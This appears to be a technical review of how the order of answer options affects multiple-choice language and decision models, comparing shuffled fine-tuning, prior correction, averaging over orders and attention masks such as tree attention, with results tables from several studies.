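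A preference for one position doesn't fully explain the failures. When Zong and colleagues moved every key to the same position, Llama 2 7B scored between 30.7% (at C) and 60.0% (at A), far above its 6.2% after the attack. They conclude that the arrangement of the wrong options also matters. These averages can't prove it, because different questions might fail at different positions, but their test with cyclic shifts is better evidence. Llama 2 7B answered 27.3% of the questions correctly in all four shifts, which put the key in every position once. For about 21% of the questions, it was therefore right with the key in each position but wrong in some other order, where only the wrong options had moved. This assumes that the shift test and the attack used identical prompts, which they may not have. MPT-7B also scored higher after the attack (3.5%) than with the key at A (0.8%), which shouldn't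 happen with identical prompts, because any question it answers correctly in every order must also be right with the key at A.

Newer models show the same effect. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), researchers gave models questions with 20 options and rearranged only the options that the model had practically ruled out when it judged each one separately. The three remaining candidates kept their positions and letters. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's, compared with 17.8% and 11.0% when all the options were shuffled. Training that only moves the correct answer around would not address this sensitivity to the order of the unlikely options.

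### Fine-tuning Llama 2 on permuted copies

Zong and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for one epoch on the training questions of ARC-Challenge and, separately, MedMCQA. For each dataset, they trained once on the original data and once with permuted copies added.

| Training | ARC-Challenge, original order | ARC-Challenge, worst case | MedMCQA, original order | MedMCQA, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
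| None | 47.0% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.4% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 14.4% |
| With permuted copies | 67.6% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 26.1% |

Worst-case accuracy divided by accuracy in the original order is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct in every order. On ARC-Challenge, this share rose from 17% without training to 29% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with fine-tuning on permuted copies. On MedMCQA, it rose from 4% to 32% and then 56%. Even after the best training, a large minority of the originally correct answers depended on the order. Zong and colleagues don't consider this training a universal solution because they want stability even on tasks the models weren't fine-tuned for.

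The permuted set probably also meant far more training. Zong and colleagues describe it as the training data augmented with "option permutations (n!)". If that means all 24 orders, one epoch contains 24 times as many examples and, at the same batch size, 24 times as many weight updates. They don't report the number of updates or a fixed-order control.

This matters most for ARC-Challenge, which has only about 1,100 training questions. One ordinary epoch is therefore very short, while 24 copies of each question would supply about 27,000 examples. The 16-point gain in the original order calls for caution, because permuted copies contain no additional science. They might have raised accuracy by teaching the model to link letters to texts more reliably, but longer training of any kind might have done the same.

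MedMCQA has more than 180,000 training questions, so even the ordinary run was long. Adding permuted copies brought a gain of only 1.8 points in the original order but 11.7 points in the worst case. The MedMCQA estimate is therefore the more credible of the two, though longer training could still explain part of the gain by increasing the model's confidence in its answers.

### A comparison with equal training

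Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, included the fixed-order control that the earlier experiment lacked. They studied Laya, an open decision model with 421 million parameters. Laya takes a question, its options and a text such as a customer's message as input. A marker precedes each option, and the network computes the option's score from its internal state at that marker. Laya therefore can't score the right option highest and then return the wrong letter. But position can still affect the scores, because the markers are at different points in the input.

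The training data had 2,818 rows, each with a message, a question about it and the correct answer. One question, for example, is whether billing, technical support or another department should handle the message. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on these rows for four epochs, once with the options in their listed order and once with a new random order in every epoch. They tested the models on 951 other questions, presenting those with three or five options in every cyclic shift and those with twelve in six random orders. The flip rate here is calculated per question.

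| Model | Flip rate | Average accuracy | Accuracy, key first | Accuracy, key last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.9% |

The flip rate fell by 18.6 points. Fine-tuning with the answer options in a fixed order produced 14.4 points of that fall, and shuffling them produced the other 4.2. Shuffling did not raise average accuracy.

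The small effect is surprising because training with a fixed order makes an easy shortcut available. If billing always comes first, a model can learn to choose the first option for payment complaints without using the options' text. A model that relied entirely on this rule would fail when the options were rotated, but the fixed-order model was 86.6% accurate across the orders. The released Laya could already match options to messages, and four epochs of training in a fixed order apparently did not undo that.

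Fine-tuning probably stabilised the answers by leaving fewer questions on which the model had low confidence. When the options were reordered, the released model changed its answer on 54% of the questions in the lowest third by confidence, but on only 8% of those in the highest third. It was also much less accurate on the questions where its answer changed (41.6%) than on the others (78.6%). But order was not the main cause of its errors. When Khan and L combined its answers over all the tested orders in a weighted vote, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

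The 4.2 points amount to 40 fewer flipped questions, from 108 with the fixed-order model to 68 with the shuffled one. Tamil accounts for 15 of those 40, with flips falling from 18 to 3 on just 28 questions. The shuffled model became more consistent in Tamil but still answered only 39.3% of the questions correctly, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. Shuffling also helped outside the languages the model handles badly, reducing the flip rate on the 605 English questions from 8.3% to 4.5%.

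### Variation between training runs

Khan and L repeated both kinds of training with different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices made during training.

| Training | Flip rate in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 7.2%, 9.6%, 7.9%, 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Fixed order | 11.4%, 13.8%, 8.6% | 11.3% |

Averaged over the runs, the difference shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.8. The best fixed-order run also flipped less often than two of the four shuffled runs. Khan and L give a 95% interval of 2.2 to 6.4 points for the effect of shuffling, but it comes from a single pair of runs and covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

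The seven runs suggest that shuffling helps, but they don't establish it. Their results can be divided into a group of three and a group of four in 35 ways. In three of these, or 8.6%, the mean of the group of three is at least as high as the actual fixed-order mean. A gap this large in favour of shuffling would therefore appear fairly often even if shuffling had no effect.

Khan and L also retested the models on the 270 twelve-option questions, using 24 random option orders instead of six. The flip rate was 35.2% for the released model, 13.0% for the fixed-order model and 10.7% for the shuffled one. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026), a follow-up on the same models, reports their worst-case accuracy, which is the share of these questions that each answered correctly in all 24 orders. It was 54% for the released model, 85% for the fixed-order model and 86% for the shuffled one, so shuffling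 added only one percentage point over fixed-order training.

Shuffling more clearly reduced the influence of the correct answer's position. After adjusting for question difficulty, Khan and L found that the fixed-order model's accuracy varied by 4.5 points across the twelve positions, more than chance would explain. The shuffled model's accuracy varied by 1.4 points, which is compatible with chance. However, almost as many of the shuffled model's individual answers changed with the order as the fixed-order model's.

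### A test with identical options

Khan and L tested for position preference by giving the models lists in which every option had the same description. They assigned the options' letter names at random, so no letter was tied to a position. A model without a preference would give each of twelve positions an average probability of 8.3%. The released Laya's averages ranged from 4% to 18%. The table shows the ratio between the highest and lowest averages, computed from unrounded values. The last row is for a different network design, which is explained in the next part.

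| Model | 3 options | 5 options | 12 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned, parallel layout | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Shuffled training did not remove the underlying preference. With twelve options, the ratio fell from 4.9 to 2.2 after shuffled training, but it fell further, to 1.4, after training without shuffling, so there is no reason to credit shuffling with the fall. With three or five options, the shuffled model's ratio was no lower than the released model's. These results don't establish that shuffling strengthens the preference either, because the test used one run of each kind and, as Khan and colleagues note, only 120 texts, with no margin of error.

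The fall in the ratio from 4.9 to 2.2 may not reflect a weaker preference. Laya divides its raw scores by a temperature before converting them into probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. According to Khan and colleagues, the temperature for twelve options is 0.5 in the released model and 5.0 in the shuffled one. If the test used these settings, a ratio of 4.9 corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 between the raw scores, and a ratio of 2.2 to a gap of about 3.9. Fine-tuning may have enlarged all the raw scores, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the preference grew relative to the influence of content, but we can't conclude from the ratios that it shrank. Temperature doesn't affect the flip rates, because it never changes which option scores highest.

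We should expect some preference for certain positions to last, because the loss hardly corrects a small bonus for a position once the correct option scores well above the others. Khan and L do not establish whether this preference lowers accuracy on messages that two options fit about equally well.

### The parallel layout

Laya's developers had already built an alternative to shuffling, the "parallel layout", into its training program. Normally, position numbers run consecutively through the options, so later options start at higher numbers. In the parallel layout, every option starts at the same number, and the main network processes each option without access to the others. A small final stage compares the options, but it receives no information about their positions. Changing the order should therefore have little effect on the model's answer.

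Khan and L fine-tuned Laya with this layout on the same rows for the same four epochs, with shuffling. The flip rate was 0.5% (five of 951 questions), and average accuracy was 86.0%. In the test with 24 orders, none of the 270 questions flipped. Worst-case accuracy was 92%, six points higher than for the shuffled model with the normal layout, and average accuracy was half a point lower.

Compared with the fixed-order model, shuffling alone reduced flips by 4.2 points, and shuffling combined with the parallel layout reduced them by 10.9, so shuffling alone achieved 39% of the combined reduction. Khan and L calculate 74% because they count everything that fine-tuning did as an effect of shuffling.

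A model trained with the normal layout must be retrained before it can use the parallel one. The parallel layout also doesn't remove label bias. When given twelve identical options, the model using it still preferred some letters about as strongly as the model trained on shuffled options did.

### Questions and labels written by a language model

Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, wrote all the messages in the Maya study, each to fit a given answer. It then labelled each message without seeing that answer, and Khan and L kept only the messages where the label matched the answer. This discarded 19% of the messages for the twelve-topic question and 36% of the support tickets in JSON, a structured data format. Ambiguous messages are the most likely both to fail this check and to flip, so the measured flip rates may be lower than they would be for real messages.

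The check can't catch mistakes that Qwen makes both times. A model from another family, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the test set, but no person checked them. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) estimated how much wrong labels reduce accuracy by corrupting labels in the same training data. Replacing 10% of them at random had no detectable effect on accuracy, while switching 20% to the most easily confused option lowered it by 7.4 points. For the 3.5% of labels that Gemma disagreed with, the paper estimates a loss of 0.1 to 1.3 points.

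Wrong labels affect the accuracy figures more directly than the flip rates, because counting flips only requires comparing a model's answers with one another. Both fine-tuned models also learned from the same labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

The style of the messages is a bigger worry. The same generator produced the training and test messages, and the shuffled model's accuracy on the twelve topics fell from 92.8% to 76.9% when Khan and colleagues put the messages in capitals. They suspect that some of its accuracy depends on Qwen's writing style. Its stability might too, but they did not repeat the flip test on the altered messages.

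### How much of the gain belongs to shuffling

In the Llama 2 experiment, the two fine-tuned models saw different option orders and probably also trained for different lengths of time. The results support training on permuted copies as a whole, but they can't show how much of the gain came from changing the order.

Khan and Misri tested longer training on Laya. They trained on 143 rows for 54 epochs instead of 4, and on 564 rows for 20 epochs instead of 4, to match the roughly 160 updates of a full run. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in each case, which could be due to chance. Extra training could still have helped Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge, because the two experiments differ. Laya was built for the kind of question Khan and Misri used, and it answered 69.4% of their test questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Their runs also shuffled the options, so the extra epochs brought new orders as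 well as more updates, and they measured accuracy rather than flips.

The rows, labels and number of epochs were the same in the Maya study, so a difference can be attributed to shuffling. The size of the effect remains uncertain. The estimate of 2.8 points comes from seven overlapping runs of one small model that gives each option its own score, tested on the kinds of question it had trained on. Shuffling may do more for a language model that has to return a letter, where a weak link between letters and option texts leaves more room for improvement.

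It is less clear whether the stability carries over to other questions. Khan and colleagues tested the released model and the shuffled model on requests to a human resources department, which were not in the training data, and on a mix of these requests and the twelve topics. In an unplanned analysis, accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher when the correct option came first than when it came last. They did not test the fixed-order model on these questions, so the result can't show whether shuffling reduced the gap.

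Neither experiment gives good evidence that shuffling itself makes a model more accurate on average. The 16-point gain on ARC-Challenge may come from longer training, and in the Maya study, where training was equal, accuracy was 0.3 points higher with the fixed order.

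## How does shuffling compare with other ways to remove order effects?

Shuffled training is meant to teach a model to ignore the order of the options. A developer can instead correct the model's answers afterwards, average them over several orders, or change the network so that it gets no information about the order. The parallel layout in the Maya study is based on the last of these ideas. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at Cornell University tested all of these methods on the same decision model.

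### Correcting for a preferred position

If a model favours one position equally on every question, a developer can measure that preference and divide it out. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, proposed a method called PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) for models that answer with a letter. It assumes that the model's probability for a letter is proportional to the product of a prior for that letter and a belief in the text next to it:

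observed(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(text next to the letter).

The procedure has three steps.

1. Take a small sample of the questions, typically 5%, and ask each one in all its cyclic shifts.
2. For each letter, take the geometric mean of its probabilities over the shifts. Every text has stood next to every letter once, so the beliefs contribute the same factor to each letter and cancel out. This leaves the prior, which PriDe averages over the sample.
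3. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model's prior is 0.6 for the first position and 0.4 for the second, and its belief is 0.55 for Mercury and 0.45 for Venus. With Mercury first, it gives the two positions probabilities of 0.647 and 0.353. With Venus first, it gives them 0.551 and 0.449, so it picks the first option both times. Each position's geometric mean across the two orders is 0.597 for the first and 0.398 for the second, the same 3 to 2 ratio as the priors. Dividing 0.551 by 0.6 and 0.449 by 0.4, then rescaling, gives Venus 0.45 and Mercury 0.55, and the corrected model picks Mercury in both orders.

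PriDe doesn't require the correct answers. With a 5% sample and K options per question, it adds an average of (K − 1)/20 runs of the network per question, which is 0.15 for four options and 7.5 for 151.

The estimated prior combines label bias and position preference, because each letter keeps its place. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the letters seem to have mattered more than position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured its accuracy on MMLU separately for questions whose correct answer was at A, B, C and D. The standard deviation of the four accuracies was 5.5 points with ordinary lists, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model return the option's text. But removing the letters slightly increased the standard deviation for two Llama 2 models on MMLU, and it usually lowered accuracy.

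PriDe can't correct a preference that changes from question to question, because opposite preferences cancel out in the estimated prior.

### Averaging over several orders

Averaging works even when the model's position preference varies between questions. The developer asks the same question with the options in several orders, averages the probability each option's text receives, whatever its letter, and picks the option with the highest average. If the developer uses all K! orders of the K options, the result doesn't depend on the original order. With fewer orders, it may. For example, the four cyclic shifts of ABCD are different from the four cyclic shifts of DCBA, so the two sets can give different averages.

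A program can get the same answer for every incoming order by sorting the options alphabetically first, even if it runs the model only once. But the model would still favour whichever option landed in its preferred position, and rewording an option could move it and change the answer. A flip rate of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the model ignores position.

For long lists, a filtered ensemble reduces the number of orders by making a shortlist. The model judges each option separately with a yes-or-no question. The program keeps the most probable options until they account for 99% of the total probability, with a minimum of three, and averages over the cyclic shifts of that shortlist. The original order of the options has no effect because the separate scores determine the order of the shortlist. Liu and colleagues took this design from *Consider, Then Choose*.

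### Processing options in parallel

Tree attention builds order invariance into the network. In a transformer, each attention layer updates a token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a mask determines which ones it may use. Tree attention uses a mask that stops the options from using each other's tokens, and it starts every option at the same position number.

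The table shows which information each row can use. "Ordinary only" marks connections that the usual mask allows and tree attention removes. The example assumes a 20-token question and options of up to three tokens each.

| Tokens of | Question | Venus | Mercury | Mars | First position number with tree attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Venus | yes | yes | no | no | 21 |
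| Mercury | yes | ordinary only | yes | no | 21 |
| Mars | yes | ordinary only | ordinary only | yes | 21 |
| Read-out token | yes | yes | yes | yes | 24 |

Within the question and within each option, a token still uses only itself and earlier tokens, so the words keep their order. The read-out token comes after the options, and the model scores each option by comparing its final vector with that of the read-out token.

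An attention layer computes

new vector of token i = (Σ w_ij · v_j) / (Σ w_ij),

where the sums run over the tokens j that token i may use. The weight w_ij and the vector v_j depend only on the tokens' current vectors and position numbers. It follows that the scores are the same in every order:

1. Before the first layer, Mercury's tokens have the same vectors and position numbers wherever Mercury stands in the list.
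2. In each layer, Mercury's tokens use only the question and Mercury itself. These inputs don't change with the order, so neither do the results.
3. The read-out token uses all the options, but changing the order of the terms in a sum doesn't change the total.
4. Every vector that enters the scores is therefore the same in every order, and so are the scores.

Both changes are necessary. With ordinary position numbers, Mercury's numbers would depend on its place in the list, and with the ordinary mask, its vectors would depend on which options came before it.

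The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. At 16-bit precision, Liu and colleagues' trained model gave different answers for at most 0.06% of the pairs of orders in any test set. At 32-bit precision, its answers never changed.

### Ten existing models

Before comparing remedies, Liu and colleagues measured order sensitivity in eight open decision models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two commercial services, TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. Larger models tended to be more stable, but even the 27-billion-parameter Mammoth fell from 77.3% to 66.9%.

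The losses build up when a model makes a series of decisions. On web tasks, where a model chooses one page element after another, Mammoth's worst-case success rate fell from 88.8% of its average rate at the first step to 53.8% by the fifth. By then, eight of the ten models had worst-case rates below half their average rates.

Longer lists of options also led to larger drops in accuracy. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a voice assistant, the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's service was 97.8% of its average with four options, but only 44.2% with all 151.

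Part of this growth comes from testing longer lists in more orders, which can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. Liu and colleagues tested each K-option question in K scrambled orders, so that every option appeared once in every position. The flip rate per pair doesn't automatically rise with the number of orders tested. For OpenAI's service, it was 13.5% on the full CLINC150 list and 37.9% on MMLU-Pro, although accuracy dropped by 47.8 points on CLINC150 and only 21.1 on MMLU-Pro. The effect of the number of orders matters less when comparing remedies on the same test set, because that number is nearly always the same.

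### Shuffling against two different baselines

For the controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open language model, and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that scores options. They trained it on 891,107 examples from 48 public datasets, with the correct answers balanced across positions. They then tested eight methods on this design and ran training three times for each trained version.

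Three of the seven test sets were out-of-domain: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MASSIVE, which has voice-assistant requests with 60 options. The training data included the training portions of the other four. The last column of the table averages the results on those four.

| Training | Accuracy drop | Average accuracy, all sets | Average accuracy, out-of-domain | Average accuracy, other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
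| One epoch (baseline) | 10.4 points | 67.9% | 59.5% | 74.3% |
| Two epochs, reshuffled | 9.8 points | 68.6% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Four epochs, reshuffled | 9.5 points | 67.7% | 57.1% | 75.6% |
| Four epochs, fixed order | 14.2 points | 67.1% | 56.9% | 74.8% |

Shuffling looks more effective when compared with the fixed-order control than with the baseline. Four reshuffled epochs reduced the accuracy drop by 4.7 points, or a third, relative to the control, but by only 0.9 points relative to the baseline.

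The number of epochs explains the difference. According to the paper's appendix, the baseline trained for one epoch on questions whose options Liu and colleagues had already shuffled once. It therefore saw each question once with the options in random order, as a model does in one epoch of shuffled training. Comparing it with the four-epoch version shows the effect of three more epochs of shuffled training, not the effect of shuffling itself.

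The fixed-order control isolates the effect of changing the order between epochs. Repeating the same lists raised the accuracy drop from 10.4 to 14.2 points, while reshuffling them reduced it to below 10.4. Reshuffling gave a smaller drop than the control on all seven test sets, by 3.2 to 6.5 points, and reduced the mean flip rate per pair from 16.5% to 11.0%. This is better evidence for shuffling than the Maya study because it covers more kinds of question and the difference is consistent.

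The extra epochs, rather than the new orders, seem to have lowered out-of-domain accuracy. It fell by 2.4 points after four epochs with reshuffled options and by 2.6 after four with fixed orders, while accuracy rose on the sets that resembled the training data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training questions that don't help it answer new ones.

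The accuracy drop can also shrink because average accuracy falls. On MMLU-Pro, four reshuffled epochs cut the drop from 17.1 to 13.3 points, but average accuracy fell from 38.7% to 35.1%. Worst-case accuracy barely changed, from 21.6% to 21.8%. Over all seven sets, worst-case accuracy rose from 57.5% to 58.8% after two reshuffled epochs and was 58.2% after four.

A developer who can train once on a large, balanced dataset therefore gains little from adding epochs with reshuffled answer options. If a smaller dataset calls for several epochs, the developer should reshuffle the options between them, because the same training with a fixed order produces a model that is less stable and no more accurate.

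### Results by number of options

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of options while keeping the questions the same. These are the accuracy drops on MASSIVE, in points:

| Method | 4 options | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Two epochs, reshuffled | 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Four epochs, reshuffled | 0.9 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
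| Four epochs, fixed order | 1.1 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| Average over eight random orders | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Reshuffled training again gave smaller drops than four epochs in a fixed order, but it did worse than the baseline with ten or more options. With 60 options, the drop after four reshuffled epochs was 4.1 points larger than the baseline's. Four epochs can put the correct answer in at most four of the 60 positions, which may limit what the model learns about long lists.

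Reshuffling did better on CLINC150. With all 151 options, the drop was 10.7 points for the baseline, 9.6 after four reshuffled epochs and 16.1 after four epochs with the order fixed. The training data included CLINC150 but not MASSIVE, so the extra epochs may have helped with familiar labels but made the model less stable on new ones. Each test used only 200 questions, and results varied by a few points between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

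### Accuracy and cost of the alternatives

The next table compares the methods over all seven test sets. The times are for answering one question on one graphics card, using MMLU-Pro for lists of up to ten options and CLINC150 for lists of 151. Liu and colleagues didn't time PriDe or reshuffled training.

| Method | Passes per question | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Median time, up to 10 options | Median time, 151 options |
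|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 36 ms | 41 ms |
| PriDe | 1 + (K − 1)/20 | 67.9% | 12.5 points | – | – |
| Four reshuffled epochs | 1 | 67.7% | 9.5 points | – | – |
| Average over two random orders | 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 points | 47 ms | 81 ms |
| Average over eight random orders | 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 81 ms | 268 ms |
| Filtered ensemble | 1 + shortlist | 68.5% | 0 | 138 ms | 2,768 ms |
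| Separate encoding | K + 1 | 60.5% | 0 | 39 ms | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, added after training | 1 | 66.8% | 0 | 39 ms | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, used in training | 1 | 67.9% | 0 | 39 ms | 44 ms |

PriDe made the drop larger, mainly on the three sets with long lists and few questions. On CLINC150, it had to estimate a preference for each of 151 positions from a 5% sample of only ten questions. On the four larger sets, it changed the drop by less than a point. Temperature scaling, which adjusts how evenly the probabilities are spread at each position, had no effect on the mean drop. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the baseline's order sensitivity is specific to the question, so one correction for all questions can't remove it.

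PriDe may still help models that answer with letters. The baseline scores options without letters, and balanced answer keys had removed one source of a general preference before the test.

Averaging reduces the drop and slightly raises accuracy, and the compute it needs is predictable. Each time the number of orders doubled, the remaining drop shrank by between a quarter and a third. The filtered ensemble removed the drop completely, but its shortlists were often long. On CLINC150 it needed 98 passes per question on average, so the filter kept about 97 of the 151 options.

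Separate encoding processes each option without the question or the other options, then compares the result with a summary of the question. The order of the options therefore can't affect its answer, and developers can store the encoded options for reuse. But the model can't interpret an option in light of the question, and out-of-domain accuracy was 10.7 points below the baseline. The loss was greatest on the 205 negated questions, where separate encoding answered 44.4% correctly, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. For example, when asked "Which of these does NOT belong in the family of electromagnetic waves?", it chose X-rays instead of sound, apparently because X-rays fit the topic. It did better than the baseline on BANKING77, a set of requests to a bank (90.6% against 88.9%), so it can suit tasks with a fixed list of labels seen in training.

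Tree attention avoids most of this loss because each option can still use the question. Liu and colleagues' model trained with tree attention matched the baseline's average accuracy. Each training step took 1.2 times as long, which adds far less training time than extra epochs do. The model answered short questions almost as fast as the baseline, but on long documents the median time rose from 413 to 598 ms. Reshuffling the options doesn't change how such a model trains, because every order produces the same training loss and the same update to the weights.

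The eight methods did not include sorting the options alphabetically before one ordinary pass. If the baseline is about as accurate with alphabetical order as with a random one, sorting would match trained tree attention in this table, with an accuracy near 67.9% and no drop. But the model would still be more likely to choose options in certain positions. For example, when a model chooses between software tools, a supplier might win more requests by picking a name that sorts into one of those positions.

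The comparison covers one family of base models and one training recipe. Released models show that better training can compensate for some order sensitivity. Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention scored 74.3% in every order. The slightly larger d3-mini averaged 78.9% and scored 72.7% in the worst case, which was not statistically significantly different from 74.3%.

### Masks in general language models

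McIlroy-Young, Brown and colleagues (2024) developed the same idea earlier for models that generate text, and called it Set-Based Prompting in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. A developer marks where the set of options begins and ends, and the program changes the attention mask and position numbers without changing the model's weights. This guarantees that the order of the options doesn't affect the output, but it can lower accuracy because the model has never processed input in this form.

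Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, tried to recover the loss by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the new format. Training it only to make the correct answer's text more probable lowered accuracy on all three test sets. A wrong option's text can become more probable at the same time, and this loss doesn't penalise that. They got better results from a margin loss,

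L = max(0, m − (p − n)),

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct text, n is the highest such value among the wrong texts, and m is the required lead. The loss reaches zero once the correct option leads by m.

After this training, the model was more accurate than the original on CommonsenseQA, which it had not trained on, even when the original got credit for being right in either of two orders. Fine-tuning on ordinary lists helped less when the test used Set-Based Prompting. The decision model in the Cornell comparison probably didn't need a margin loss because its probabilities across the options must add up to 1, so raising the correct option's probability lowers the others.

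*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) also lets tokens use later tokens, as well as earlier ones, within the question and within each option. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets. With the options in random order, Set-LLM was more accurate than the ordinary model in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in the worst case it was more accurate in all 20. It was also more accurate than a majority vote over the tested orders in 16 of the 20, with one run per question instead of up to 24.

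For Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, the ordinary fine-tuned model averaged 56.3% and scored 26.9% in the worst case, while Set-LLM scored 65.0% in every order. Much of this gain depended on extra training on about 10,000 general instructions, which gave the model practice with the new design. Without it, Set-LLM scored 57.8%. The ordinary model gained only about a point from the same extra training.

Egressy and Stühmer also tested a version in which every token in the prompt can use every other. Shared position numbers alone make this version order-invariant, but the input no longer shows which words belong together. For example, swapping "great" and "awful" in the options "Paris is great" and "London is awful" gives the network the same collection of words and position numbers. This version scored 51.3% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 57.8% when the mask stopped the options from using each other's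 tokens.

These experiments show that masks can work in text-generating models, but they don't show how masks compare with shuffling in those models. The baselines in *Set-LLM* don't isolate the effect of reshuffling options in training.

### Voting, fine-tuning and a fixed budget

A developer may be unable to change a model's attention mask, or may want to keep an existing design. The choice is then mostly between training the model once to give stable answers and using extra computation for every answer.

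Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, compared these approaches on four datasets, using three models with about 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights, without correct labels, using a loss that penalises changes in an option's probability when the order changes. After this training, reversing the list changed the answer to 52% fewer questions on average. PriDe made recall more even across the letters, but almost tripled the variance of an option's probability across orders. This agrees with the Cornell finding that a general correction can leave individual answers unstable.

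The average for fine-tuning hides large differences between models. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, the share of changed answers fell only from 63.3% to 62.3%.

Their voting method averages an option's scores over many orders. It raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. On QASC, a science dataset with eight options per question, accuracy rose by 21 to 35 points. Gains that large need an independent check, since averaging added at most 1.7 points on any test set in the Cornell comparison.

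Guda, Francis and colleagues made voting cheaper by processing the question once and reusing the stored result for every order. With k orders, this saves a share of tokens equal to

(k − 1) × question / [k × (question + options)].

The saving can't exceed the question's share of the prompt, because the program still has to process the options in every order. With a 60-token question, 40 tokens of options and 24 orders, it processes 1,020 tokens instead of 2,400, a saving of 57.5%. The reduced total is still about ten times the 100 tokens of a single pass. The measured savings ranged from 36% to 55%.

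*Bits or permutations?* tests whether a fixed amount of computation is better used to run extra answer orders or to store the model's weights more precisely. The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks, and simulated storing each weight in 16, 8, 6, 4 or 3 bits. They measured computation by the amount of weight data read, so a 6-bit pass counts as about 0.39 of a 16-bit pass.

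| Comparison | Relative cost | Accuracy difference, 0.6B | Accuracy difference, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders at 6 bits against one at 16 bits | 0.78 against 1.00 | +4.1 points | +3.2 points |
| Two orders at 8 bits against one at 16 bits | 1.03 against 1.00 | +3.0 points | +2.8 points |
| Two orders at 4 bits against one at 8 bits | 0.53 against 0.52 | −8.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Four orders at 4 bits against one at 16 bits | 1.06 against 1.00 | −1.7 points | −0.7 points |

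The differences in the last row could be due to chance. Reducing the weights to 6 bits did not lower accuracy, so the best use of the budget was to store them in 6 bits and use the rest to run up to four orders. At 4 bits, rounding lowered accuracy by more than running two orders raised it, and at 3 bits both models scored close to chance however many orders they used. If a computer processes several orders together, it reads the weights only once, and extra orders use much less of the budget than this calculation assumes.

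Averaging helped these models more than it helped the Cornell baseline. Averaging over four orders at 16 bits raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 points for the baseline, which was built from the same family of models. The baseline had already trained on hundreds of thousands of questions with shuffled options, which may have left less for averaging to correct. The benchmarks also differ, so the gains are not directly comparable. Even after averaging over all four cyclic shifts, Qwen3-1.7B gave a different answer on 15.3% of questions when the researchers reversed the list before shifting it.

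### What masks give up

Tree attention assigns no letters to the options, so an option such as "both A and C" has nothing to refer to. Adding letters would create other problems. If the letters stay in their places, reordering the list can turn "A. Venus" into "C. Venus", which changes the model's input. If each letter moves with its text, reordering doesn't change the answer, but the model may still prefer some letters. Egressy and Stühmer removed option numbering for this reason.

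"All of the above" is less of a problem, because it can mean "all the other options". The tokens of that phrase can't use the other options, but the read-out token can, so in principle it could detect that they all fit the question and then match "All of the above". It has to compare them near the end of the network's computation, whereas an ordinary model can start comparing options as it processes the list. Liu and colleagues did not test options that refer to each other.

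Their results on other questions suggest that late comparison is often sufficient. On 1,035 questions that asked for something like the "best", "main" or "largest", tree attention scored 67.6% and the baseline 66.5%. Some of these questions require only recall, so they don't strictly test whether a model can compare options.

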